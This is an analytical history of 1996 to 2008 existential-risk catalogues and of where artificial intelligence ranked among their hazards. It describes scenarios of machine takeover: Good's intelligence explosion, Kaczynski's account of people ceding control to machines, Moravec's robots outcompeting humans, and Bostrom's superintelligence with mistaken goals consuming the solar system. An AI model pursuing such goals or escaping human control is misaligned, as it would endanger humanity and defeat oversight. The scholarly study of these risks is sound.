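# Where artificial intelligence ranked among hazards in early existential-risk catalogues

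## The catalogues compared, and three ways to measure a hazard's place in them

Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Between 1996 and 2008, a handful of academics and one American judge published catalogues of these dangers, meaning books, papers and surveys that list and compare several hazards to humanity as a whole. The hazards included nuclear war, engineered disease, self-copying machines too small to see, accidents in particle physics and artificial intelligence. The rank of artificial intelligence among them was far from settled, and some of these writers put it first only in the early 2010s.

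### Five works, 1996 to 2008

The earliest of the five main works is *The End of the World* (1996) by John Leslie, professor of philosophy at the University of Guelph in Canada. Leslie went through the possible causes of human extinction, from deadly diseases to high-energy physics, and looked five centuries ahead. His publisher called the book the first comprehensive survey of its kind. Its larger purpose was to defend the doomsday argument, a piece of probabilistic reasoning that Leslie credits to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. If humanity were to last for millions of years, the people alive now would belong to a tiny early fraction of all humans who ever live. Leslie reasons that this would make them very unusual, so living now is some evidence that humanity will not last that long.

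Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the field its central term, "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorted the ways humanity might fail into types and tried to rank them, so that people trying to prevent such disasters would know where to direct their efforts. Bostrom placed the greatest risks within "a couple of centuries or less".

Martin Rees, an astronomer who later became president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, published *Our Final Century* in 2003 (the American edition is *Our Final Hour*). He wrote to warn the general public and considered only the twenty-first century. Richard Posner, a judge on the United States Court of Appeals and a prominent legal scholar, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. He used cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, multiplying each harm by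 its probability.

The last of the five catalogues, Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), is a collection of chapters by specialists on separate dangers. In a review, Baum counted 25 authors and 22 chapters, 13 of them on a single hazard each. The editors wanted readers to compare risks, arguing that people who study them one at a time may become fixated on whichever danger is attracting attention and neglect others that are worse or easier to reduce. They set no common time horizon, but asked contributors how each risk might change over time.

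### Existential and global catastrophic risk

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He derived the definition from a grid that classifies disasters by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential disaster is global and terminal, meaning that either nobody survives or the survivors can never get back what they lost.

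Bostrom and Cirkovic considered a wider class, global catastrophic risks, which they loosely defined as risks that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A catastrophe that caused ten thousand deaths or ten billion dollars of damage would not qualify, but one that caused ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage would. They left the boundary between those points vague and said they saw no need for a sharper one. Existential risks are an especially severe subset.

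The choice between these definitions can reverse a ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic has a one-in-ten chance of killing a billion people this century and no chance of killing everyone, while a runaway experiment has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing all six billion people alive. The expected toll is 100 million deaths for the pandemic and 60 million for the experiment, so an author who ranks by expected deaths puts the pandemic first. An author who lists only existential risks puts the experiment first and leaves the pandemic out. The comparison also depends on ethics, because the experiment is far worse if one counts the billions who would never be born. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that the comparison is very sensitive to how much weight one gives to possible future people.

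Real hazards also change place depending on whether a catalogue covers existential risks or global catastrophes. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that neither a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan nor a conventional world war would be an existential risk, horrible as both would be. The 2008 editors include the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed at least 20 to 50 million people, among their examples of global catastrophes, but Bostrom's 2002 paper put influenza epidemics among the disasters that are "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. Conversely, an existential disaster need not kill many people. One of Bostrom's scenarios is a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to make itself permanent and stops all further progress.

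Artificial intelligence tends to rank higher under the narrower definition. Bostrom and Cirkovic observed that with superintelligent machines, as with particle accelerators, people may be either completely safe or doomed. Wars and plagues, by contrast, vary widely in scale, and most are survivable.

### The rival hazards

Nuclear war was the best documented of the dangers. The world held about 26,000 nuclear weapons in 2007, down from a peak of 65,000 in 1986, and the United States and Russia owned about 96 per cent. Bostrom and Cirkovic cite studies in which an all-out war kills 35 to 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of Russians. Those deaths would still leave most of humanity alive. The argument that nuclear war could cause extinction rests largely on nuclear winter, in which soot from the war blocks sunlight, the climate cools and harvests fail far from any target. Bostrom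 argued in 2002 that nobody understood these climatic effects well, and that being unable to rule out extinction was enough to make all-out nuclear war an existential risk.

The worry about engineered pathogens was that someone might combine properties that rarely occur together in nature. Bostrom imagined a virus with a very high death rate and a latency long enough for carriers to spread it before they fell ill. Both he and the 2008 editors cited an accident in which Australian researchers trying to sterilise mice for pest control added a gene to a mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed the mice. Bostrom put the death rate among vaccinated mice at 50 per cent in 2002, while in the 2008 introduction the figure is 100 per cent. Unlike a bomb, an engineered pathogen needs no rare material or large plant, and it can spread around the world from a single release.

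Molecular nanotechnology did not yet exist when the last of these works appeared. The idea, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler first set out in detail, is to build objects molecule by molecule, with millions of microscopic tools working in parallel. A factory of such tools could build another factory. "Grey goo" is the accident in which self-copying machines escape and consume the living world. Bostrom worried more about deliberate misuse, because careful engineers could prevent the accident, for instance by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. Leslie expected that grey goo would not be possible for another two or three centuries.

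Physics disasters are the strangest entries. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert whatever it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. To explain vacuum decay, a worse disaster, Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, an article that appeared shortly before his book, compares the field that fills space to a ball resting in a hollow. A violent enough shove from an accelerator might knock it into the valley below, and the change would then spread outward at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy. The standard reply is that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for billions of years without causing such a disaster, often with energies above anything a planned accelerator could reach. Leslie doubted this reply in the case of strangelets, because cosmic rays might produce only minuscule lumps high in the atmosphere, which decay before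 they can grow. Bostrom and Cirkovic thought the true risk was probably zero, but they still counted it because a subjective risk remains as long as nobody can be certain that the physics is right, and decisions have to rest on what people know.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

These authors used "superintelligence" to mean something well beyond a clever program. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) describes it as far more effective than human brains in all intellectual endeavours, including strategy, science and invention. A superintelligence could also begin as a human mind. Bostrom's 2002 paper considers an "upload", a person's mind transferred from the brain to a computer, which then works out how to make itself smarter.

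The argument that such a mind could arrive suddenly is older than any of the catalogues. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. An extract from one of Bostrom's later books on the quotation site Bookmate includes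 this condition.

Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2008 volume's chapter on artificial intelligence, acknowledges that many people have since questioned this. Better machines alone do not imply an explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a smarter designer may only keep pace with the growing difficulty, and progress would be steady or even slow. Good's definition does not rule this out.

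Bostrom and Cirkovic also separate the question of how steep the rise would be from the question of when it would begin. Someone can believe that machines will take a very long time to match an ordinary person's reasoning but will then quickly surpass it. An author who believes both could reasonably rank the hazard low among the dangers of the next few decades and high among those of the next few centuries.

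### Rank, probability and space

The weight an author gave a hazard can show in the hazard's stated rank, its stated probability, or the space and analysis it received.

Rank seems the most direct evidence, but few authors supplied it, and a numbered list is easy to mistake for a ranking. Bostrom did rank his scenarios in 2002, and he put badly programmed superintelligence fourth among sudden extinctions, though he called the order rough and meant it mainly as a basis for discussion. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), the engineer Ronald Bracewell's review of Leslie's book in Times Higher Education, reproduces Leslie's headings for nine man-made risks that Leslie thought people often failed to recognise. Unwillingness to rear children is first and "disasters connected with computers" is fourth. Nothing in Bracewell's account suggests that the numbers stand for likelihood, so this fourth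 place probably means little.

Stated probabilities are more precise, but nearly all of them cover every hazard together, so they don't show where any one hazard ranked. Bostrom's 2009 essay listed several estimates of the total risk: Leslie gave a 30 per cent chance that humanity would fail to survive five centuries, Rees put the odds of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than even, Posner called the risk "significant" without giving a number, and Bostrom himself had thought any figure below 25 per cent misguided. These estimates also cover different periods. Leslie's 30 per cent, spread evenly over five centuries, is only about 7 per cent a century. The 2009 essay applies Bostrom's own figure to "this century", but the passage in the 2002 paper names no date.

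A total also does not show how much each hazard contributes to it. Leslie wrote in his article that the doomsday argument had raised his estimate from about 5 per cent to 40. That argument concerns how soon humanity will end, whatever the cause, so it raises the total without ranking computers above bombs. Bracewell complained that Leslie assessed the risks one by one but then gave the figure he felt inclined to give, instead of combining them by the ordinary actuarial method. Bostrom suspected a bias in all such totals, because people who think the threats severe are more likely to write books about them. Separate figures for each hazard were rare, but an informal survey at an Oxford conference in 2008 asked for them.

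The remaining measure is the space each hazard gets, which anyone can count. Even within one short paper, a lower-ranked hazard can get more space than a higher-ranked one. In Bostrom's list of sudden extinctions, superintelligence is fourth and gets one paragraph, while physics disasters are eighth and get five.

The 2008 editors warned against reading page counts as a sign of how seriously they took a risk. They included some chapters because the risk had turned out to be small and the method of showing this was instructive. They thought large-scale conventional war deserved a chapter, but the book has none on it. Pages can also go to topics other than hazards. Allemang (1996), reviewing Leslie's book, found that the doomsday theory took up a disproportionate amount of it. Artificial intelligence has 38 pages in the 2008 volume and nuclear war has 21, but Yudkowsky spent a substantial part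 of his chapter correcting misconceptions about a subject most readers had never considered, whereas most readers already knew what a nuclear war was.

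## Computers in lists of human extinction dangers before 2002

Before Bostrom tried to rank extinction risks in 2002, the few people who wrote about them mostly just listed them. Several of these lists include computers as one danger among many, but the writers rarely said how much of the total risk they assigned to any one danger. Later writers repeatedly referred to the list in Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996).

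### Leslie's list

Leslie's list has 23 numbered headings, followed by some dangers that come from ideas. Bracewell copied the headings into his review in Times Higher Education.

| Leslie's group | Entries, in his order |
|---|---|
| Risks already well recognised | Nuclear war; biological war; chemical war; loss of the ozone layer; greenhouse warming; pollution; disease |
| Often unrecognised, natural | Volcanoes; asteroids and comets; an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other huge explosions in space; the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
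| Often unrecognised, man-made | Unwillingness to have children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; failure of another technology that had become vital, perhaps in farming; a new big bang made in a laboratory; a phase transition that destroys everything; extraterrestrials; something unknown |
| Risks from philosophy (examples) | Threats linked to religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism (the view that only the reduction of suffering matters); the prisoner's dilemma |

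Leslie sorted his entries by how well people in the 1990s already recognised them. Nuclear and biological war come in the opening group because they were well known, and computers come later because few people thought of them as a threat to human survival.

A danger also did not have to be likely to make the list. In *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct* (2010), Leslie recalled that the book had even mentioned a "tiny risk" from a worldwide economic collapse caused by debt and derivatives trading. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, called the book "a bit of a mess" and complained that Leslie had piled up scenarios with little regard for order or plausibility. Some headings also overlap. A nuclear war that began with a computer error would belong under both nuclear war and computers, and the collapse of a computer network would fit under the breakdown of a complex system, which Leslie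 counted as a natural disaster.

### Four dangers from computers

The computer entry covers several dangers. Leslie included four of them in one paragraph of the article he published shortly before the book.

One was that computers controlled nuclear weapons to a degree that governments kept secret. He gave no example in the article, but Allemang found detailed and up-to-date material in the book about false alarms in military detection systems. Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* describes one from 3 June 1980. At 1:26 a.m., the display at the command post of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, though none were coming. Even a computer without intelligence can be dangerous in this way if it is wrong when the people relying on it have only minutes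 to decide.

Leslie also worried that computer-run information systems might "break down catastrophically". In *Moths to the Flame*, Gregory Rawlins describes how the whole AT&T long-distance telephone network crashed on 15 January 1990 because of one faulty line in a program of more than a million lines. However, Leslie's article does not explain how the collapse of a network would kill everyone.

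The other two dangers involve machines that can outthink people. Leslie reported that artificial intelligence researchers often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. He added that computers themselves might soon be working to replace humanity. That sentence is the closest the article comes to the later idea of a machine takeover. Leslie did not explain why machines would want to replace humanity or how they would do it, and he did not mention Good's intelligence explosion in the article.

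Finally, people might choose to be replaced. Several of the same researchers suggested that it might be good if computers replaced everyone, since the machines could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this. Leslie objected, partly because he doubted that computers would ever be conscious. He summarised the threats again in *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999), where the only computer danger in the abstract was "computers replacing humans entirely". He may still have worried about weapons and networks, since an abstract has little room.

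When Leslie wrote that full-sized computers "pose the main threat in the near future", he was comparing them with the highly miniaturised computers that would let nanomachines copy themselves. The sentence before this remark is about grey goo, a disaster he thought was probably two or three centuries away. Nothing in the article suggests that he feared computers more than nuclear war or new diseases.

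Leslie put full-sized computers first in time because they already existed and were running weapons and information systems, whereas nobody had built a self-copying nanomachine. The researchers forecast that even the overtaking of humans would come within a century. Leslie gave one sentence each to weapons and networks, the present dangers, and four to machines that overtake or replace people.

### The doomsday argument and Leslie's figures

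Leslie called his initial figure of 5 per cent a "guesstimate" and based it on his survey of the dangers, which began with nuclear war. The doomsday argument raised it to 40 per cent.

The argument compares the share of all humans, past and future, who are alive now under different assumptions about how long humanity will survive. Because the population has grown so fast, roughly one in ten humans who have lived so far are alive now, and the share would stay close to that if humanity died out soon. It might be one in 10,000 if humanity survived for many more centuries, or less than one in ten million if it settled the galaxy. An observation supports whichever hypothesis makes it less surprising.

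Reilly illustrates the reasoning with a lottery. You think it 98 per cent likely that 1,000 people have entered and 2 per cent likely that only 10 have, and your ticket is among the first three drawn. The chance of this is 3 in 10 with 10 entrants and 3 in 1,000 with 1,000, so it is a hundred times more probable in the small lottery. Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, therefore multiplies the odds of the small lottery by 100, from 2:98 to about 2:1. This raises its probability from 2 per cent to 67 per cent.

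By the same rule, Leslie gave the argument much less weight than his numbers imply. Suppose that people alive now would make up one in ten of all humans if extinction came early and one in 10,000 if it did not. Being alive now is then a thousand times more probable if extinction comes early, which raises a starting probability of 5 per cent to about 98 per cent. Going from 5 to 40 per cent requires a factor of only about 13.

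In the 1999 abstract, Leslie gives one reason for caution when he mentions a weakened form of the argument that allows for an indeterministic world. The number of tickets in a lottery is settled before the draw, but if chance and human choices have yet to settle how many people will ever live, there is no fixed total to infer from anyone's place in the sequence.

Many readers rejected the doomsday argument even in this form. Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, sympathised with the main thrust of the book but found the argument unconvincing. Mark Greenberg, in the London Review of Books' *Apocalypse not just now*, called it a "probabilistic illusion" that rests on hidden assumptions. Reilly thought the chief objection was that anyone in the past could have used it. A Roman could have said that he was very unlikely to be among the earliest humans, and he would have been wrong to expect the end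 soon. Leslie answered that the Roman happened to be early, which was indeed unlikely, but that the population explosion of the last two centuries has changed the odds. If the critics are right, Leslie's estimate goes back to about 5 per cent.

Later writers attached a different figure, 30 per cent, to the book. Bostrom (2009) describes it as "partly based" on the doomsday argument. Bill Joy's *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) gives it as "at least 30 percent" and adds that the probability is substantially higher for anyone who accepts the doomsday argument. Joy's "at least" is closer to Leslie's wording, because the passage Bracewell quotes from the book puts the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bostrom's account of the doomsday argument's role fits Leslie's article better, since Leslie's estimate there was only 5 per cent before he applied the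 argument.

None of these figures is an estimate for artificial intelligence. Leslie could have reached the same totals whether he attributed almost none of the risk to computers or most of it.

It is also unclear whether the doomsday argument applies to machine replacement as it does to a plague. The argument depends on the number of observers, and in Reilly's account a long future could belong to humans or to "conscious entities" they create. If conscious machines took over and counted as part of the same population, this would begin a long future, so the argument would make the takeover seem less likely. If Leslie was right to doubt that computers could be conscious, replacement would be an early end, as extinction by plague would be.

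### Asimov, Drexler and Vinge

The science writer and novelist Isaac Asimov collected disasters before Leslie did, in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). He arranged them by how much they would destroy, from the whole universe down to human civilisation, so their order does not show how likely they are. The end of the universe would come before a nuclear war, however much more likely the war is.

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about nanotechnology, including its benefits. Joy quotes its account of a possible accident, in which artificial "bacteria" tougher than real ones could spread on the wind like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". As a defence, Drexler proposed an active shield of nanomachines that would attack dangerous ones, like an immune system for the living world. He also named thinking machines, alongside self-copying assemblers,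 as a threat to people and to life on Earth. This puts artificial intelligence near the top of a very short list, but the list covers only the technologies that interested Drexler and does not compare them with nuclear war or disease.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in his 1993 essay on the "technological singularity" that creating greater-than-human minds, which he expected within thirty years, would end the human era. He took machine intelligence more seriously than Leslie did, but he wrote about it alone, so his essay does not show how he would have weighed it against other dangers. In all three works, the place of computers depends heavily on what the author set out to write about.

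### Joy's three technologies

Joy's essay appeared in April 2000 and reached a much wider public. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, dated his anxiety to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Kurzweil's forthcoming book included a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski argued that machines could gain control without seizing power, because people would let them make more and more decisions for the sake of better results, until society became too complex to run without them and switching them off "would amount to suicide".

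Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected humans to lose out in competition with robots. Moravec's example was the land bridge that joined North and South America, after which northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output and using the money to support people.

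Joy grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could make copies of themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". He feared an engineered plague from genetics and grey goo from nanotechnology. From robotics he feared a new species, because once an intelligent robot existed, it would be only a small step to one that could make improved copies of itself. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, whereas individuals or small groups might one day be able to use the new technologies with knowledge alone. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, which would make them harder to control than weapons from government laboratories.

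Joy did not rank genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The essay's opening summary names robotics first, but his abbreviation for the group, GNR, puts genetics first and robotics last. His dates for two of them are slightly more informative. He thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030, because computers would by then be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers, the machines that could cause grey goo, "quite likely" within 20 years. In 1996, Leslie had put grey goo two or three centuries away, with the danger from computers coming first. Joy put the two within about a decade of each other, with assemblers slightly ahead.

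Bill Joy had doubted that nanotechnology would work, but he changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical. One person's news led him to move the hazard from the distant future to the next two decades, which suggests that the dates in these early lists rested on little evidence.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, for all three technologies together. He rejected defensive shields, including Drexler's, because a shield able to destroy rogue nanomachines might also attack the living world. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 that banned biological and chemical weapons. Inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, and he admitted that this would reduce privacy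 and meet strong resistance. He thought the threat of extinction from nuclear weapons was easier to deal with, since cutting the world's arsenals to about 100 weapons would remove it.

### The reply from Brown and Duguid

John Seely Brown, of the Xerox research centre PARC, and Paul Duguid (2001) criticised Joy in *Don't Count Society Out* for looking at technology in isolation, which they called "tunnel vision". They argued that forecasters extend a technical trend and leave out the governments, markets, protests and practical difficulties that decide what happens to it. In 1940, the physicist R. M. Langer predicted family nuclear rockets and cars powered by a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but about 100 were running when Brown and Duguid wrote.

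Genetically modified food was their most recent example. In the late 1990s both its supporters and its opponents thought its spread was inevitable. Then European campaigners won legal and regulatory barriers, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and Aventis CropScience, which had earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize, faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize got into other crops. Joy had written that the world was rushing ahead with "no brakes", but the example shows that society can, within a few years, slow a product that consumers dislike. It is a weaker answer to Joy's fear that one person could release a plague, because that person would not need customers.

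Brown and Duguid replied that no organism or machine replicates on its own. It needs a suitable environment, which people can change, as they did with sanitary laws and the tracking of disease. Early self-copying machines, they argued, would be weak and depend on carefully controlled conditions, so people could stop them by withdrawing those conditions. Brown and Duguid compared Joy with the economist Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning implied that the population would be 256 times larger by 2000, but it grew only about sixfold. They added that such mistakes could do harm, since Malthus's forecast had helped to justify repressive poor laws and an exaggerated fear of technology might lead people to lose their civil liberties.

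Neither point addresses the fear of intelligent machines, which might change their own environment or stop people from changing it. Brown and Duguid responded to the fear of robots by denying that they were intelligent. Computer science, they wrote, was "almost as far as it ever was" from a machine with the learning abilities, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They saw software agents as complements to people, good at sorting data and bad at judgement. Machines can now converse fluently, which weakens this part of their reply but not their argument about institutions.

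They also cited a poll of experts at the Humanoids 2000 conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" on a scale from zero to five. Their collective answer was zero, which is remarkable because the question set no time limit. Leslie had reported that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans within a century. Both reports can be true, since a machine can surpass people without displacing them, and the experts in Leslie's article may not have been the kind who went to robotics conferences.

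Leslie had included computer networks in his list of dangers. Brown and Duguid accepted that rich countries had become remarkably dependent on fragile systems, but denied that this threatened human existence. They argued that users could disconnect or shut down their machines, and that the connections that spread a computer virus also spread the cure.

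## Nick Bostrom's 2002 ranking: superintelligence fourth among sudden extinctions

Leslie and Joy had both named computers as a danger to humanity, but neither had worked out how likely that danger was compared with the others. Bostrom tried to rank the dangers in *Existential Risks*, published in March 2002. He thanked Leslie for comments on the paper and Joy for discussions. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven ways humanity might suddenly die out. Sudden extinction is only one of the paper's four classes of disaster, but machine intelligence appears in the other three as well.

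### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom took the names of his classes partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang. He defines a bang as a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that drives Earth-originating intelligent life extinct.

The other three classes depend on the idea of "posthumanity", by which Bostrom meant a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater mental and physical powers. In a crunch, human life continues but never reaches posthumanity. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything that people value.

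If the technology proved too difficult and humanity stayed at its present level for good, Bostrom would count that as a crunch. He admitted that the definition of a shriek depends on a judgement about what is desirable, but thought that a few scenarios would qualify on most reasonable views.

Each class has its own list of hazards. The crunches are the exhaustion of natural resources, a world government or other fixed social order that stops progress, a decline in inherited intelligence, technology that proves too difficult, and something unforeseen. Bostrom judged crunches much less likely than bangs. He thought shrieks had "substantial probability", but he did not say whether they were more or less likely than bangs, so it is hard to give artificial intelligence an overall rank in the paper.

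### The eleven bangs in order

Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology first. Someone with malicious intent might release self-copying robots the size of bacteria, which could eat the living world, poison it or block out its sunlight. He thought such robots would be considerably easier to build than a defence against them, so the weapon would probably exist for a time before the defence did. Like Joy, he pointed out that the technology needs no rare materials, which would make it hard to regulate. Even if the world could stop a lone attacker, states might still enter an arms race. He relied on Mark Gubrud's argument that nanotechnology would give rivals stronger reasons than nuclear weapons did to keep building up their forces and to strike first in a crisis.

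Bostrom ranked nuclear holocaust second. He mentioned that its effects on the climate were uncertain and that other countries might one day build arsenals larger than those of the Cold War. The world's plutonium stock had reached about 2,000 tons, some ten times the amount in warheads. He also thought that survivors living in Stone Age conditions might be no better at avoiding extinction than other animals.

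The third hazard is that humanity is living in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. Bostrom reasoned that a future civilisation with vast computing power might run so many detailed simulations of its ancestors that almost all minds like ours would be simulated. If so, we should take seriously the chance that ours are too. He knew that listing this next to nuclear war might look frivolous, but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out until someone refuted the argument. The danger comes from whoever runs the simulation, not from any machine that people might build. For readers who reject the argument, superintelligence moves up to third.

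In the fourth entry, the creators of the first superintelligence mistakenly give it goals that lead it to destroy humanity. They might, for example, turn a subgoal into its ultimate goal. In Bostrom's illustration, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine could do this without hostility, because more hardware helps with the problem and it has no goal that would make it spare the people whose matter it uses.

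The scenario assumes that the machine's intellectual advantage would give it enough power to carry out such a plan. Bostrom stated this assumption without defending it in this entry, and referred readers to a 2001 work by Yudkowsky on "Friendly AI" for further analysis.

A genetically engineered pathogen ranks fifth. The mousepox accident worried Bostrom partly because the researchers quickly published their results, even though scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. He doubted that anyone could keep such information secret once an open research programme had produced it. He thought medical nanotechnology might eventually remove the threat from biological weapons, while bringing dangers of its own.

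Accidental grey goo is sixth, because armies might not give engineers the chance to prevent it. Bostrom compared this with nuclear technology, which can be harmless in principle but has led to large arsenals on hair-trigger alert. Something unforeseen is seventh.

Physics disasters are eighth. The known scenarios seemed impossible under the best current theories, but Bostrom noted that physicists keep discovering strange phenomena and might find a dangerous one. Natural disease is ninth, and he asked what would happen if AIDS spread as easily as the common cold. An asteroid or comet impact is tenth. A body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, but one able to wipe out humanity would probably have to be 3 to 10 kilometres wide. The last entry is runaway global warming, which may have happened on Venus.

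Unlike Leslie, Bostrom left out hazards he thought too unlikely to end humanity, including supernovae, supervolcanoes, air pollution and a gradual loss of fertility. He also tried to rank the rest by probability, so fourth place in his list is better evidence of a hazard's perceived likelihood than fourth place in one of Leslie's groups.

The ranking is still weak evidence. Bostrom disclaimed "any firm assertions" about the order, and he gave reasons for taking each hazard seriously but hardly any for placing one above another. He explained why deliberate misuse of nanotechnology worried him more than an accident, but not why he put superintelligence just below simulation shutdown and just above an engineered virus.

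In February 2002, a contributor to an online discussion thought that if humanity were lost, the most likely causes would be ecological collapse, disease, biotechnology, nanotechnology or runaway AI, but was unsure how to rank them. Atkins (2002), in *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end*, recommended Bostrom's paper as "one of the more definitive works in this area". Atkins was not an independent judge, since he belonged to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Bostrom had thanked him for comments on the paper.

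### Rank and length compared

The table gives the number of words that Bostrom spent on each bang, without headings, reference numbers or footnotes.

| Rank | Hazard | Words | Place by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | 337 | 1 |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | 156 | 8 |
| 3 | Simulation shutdown | 200 | 6 |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | 89 | 9 |
| 5 | Genetically engineered pathogen | 213 | 5 |
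| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (grey goo) | 260 | 3 |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | 222 | 4 |
| 8 | Physics disasters | 276 | 2 |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | 57 | 11 |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | 172 | 7 |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | 64 | 10 |

Superintelligence gets about 4 per cent of the 2,046 words. Only natural disease and global warming get less. Physics disasters get three times as much, although they rank four places lower. The two nanotechnology entries together take up 597 words, or 29 per cent.

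As in the 2008 volume, the length of an entry seems to depend largely on how much explanation the hazard needs. Bostrom wrote later in the paper that there was already a vast literature on preventing nuclear war, to which he had nothing to add. Vacuum decay and strangelets took longer to explain, and he also had to say why physicists thought them impossible. This doesn't explain as well why the superintelligence entry is short, since few readers would have known the subject. The reference to Yudkowsky may have saved some space. Bostrom also presented much of the argument about how one mind could become so powerful in his discussion of shrieks.

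### The draft of 2001

The paper's first audience may also help to explain the space that nanotechnology received. The paper grew from a talk, listed in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), that Bostrom gave in Palo Alto at a gathering of the Foresight Institute on 20–22 April 2001. The institute is concerned with nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom offered its members the written version and told them that it gave "particular attention" to destructive uses of nanotechnology.

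Bostrom had circulated a draft by 12 May 2001. In the abstract he sent with it, he named nanotechnology and machine intelligence as the sources of "unprecedented opportunities and risks" and did not mention nuclear war. Before publication he added a phrase about "well-known threats such as nuclear holocaust". The change might mean that he had come to see nuclear war as a greater threat, but he may only have wanted to introduce the subject to readers outside the Foresight Institute.

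Neither the abstract nor the notice to Foresight's members gives the order of the bangs, so it is unclear from them whether superintelligence was already fourth. At least some of the text predates the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a footnote to his advice on pandemics and counter-terrorism, Bostrom says that he wrote the passage before the attacks and that American defence priorities had since moved in the direction he recommended. The overall probability may also date from the draft, because Bostrom later said he had argued it "in a paper in 2001".

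### One probability for all the hazards

Bostrom gave only one probability for existential disaster as a whole, at least 25 per cent. He called it a subjective opinion and said the best estimate might be considerably higher.

Bostrom described two ways of reaching such a figure. The direct way is to estimate the probability of each disaster and add up the probabilities. For this, he wrote, one would want to know how much harder it is to build a reliable defence against nanomachines than to build a dangerous nanomachine, and how likely superintelligence is to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He gave no numbers for either.

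The indirect way starts from general facts about the world and bears only on the total risk. For example, nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations, perhaps because most civilisations destroy themselves once they reach a certain level of technology, or perhaps because life very rarely gets as far as it has on Earth. Bostrom thought the evidence was compatible with the second, more comforting explanation. He also declined to follow Leslie on the doomsday argument, because he believed some of the conditions for applying it did not hold.

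If the ranking is right, three bangs are at least as likely as badly programmed superintelligence, which therefore accounts for at most a quarter of the probability of all bangs. If the total risk were exactly 25 per cent, all of it came from bangs, and the probabilities could simply be added, extinction through badly programmed superintelligence would have a probability of at most 6.25 per cent. With a total of 40 per cent, the upper limit would be 10 per cent. The ranking sets no lower limit, so the probability could also be a small fraction of 1 per cent. The upper limit does not apply to anything machines might do short of sudden extinction.

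### Machine intelligence among the shrieks

Three of the four shrieks involve a mind or machine of more than human intelligence, and the remaining one is the catch-all "something unforeseen". Bostrom wrote that he had tried to order all four lists by approximate probability.

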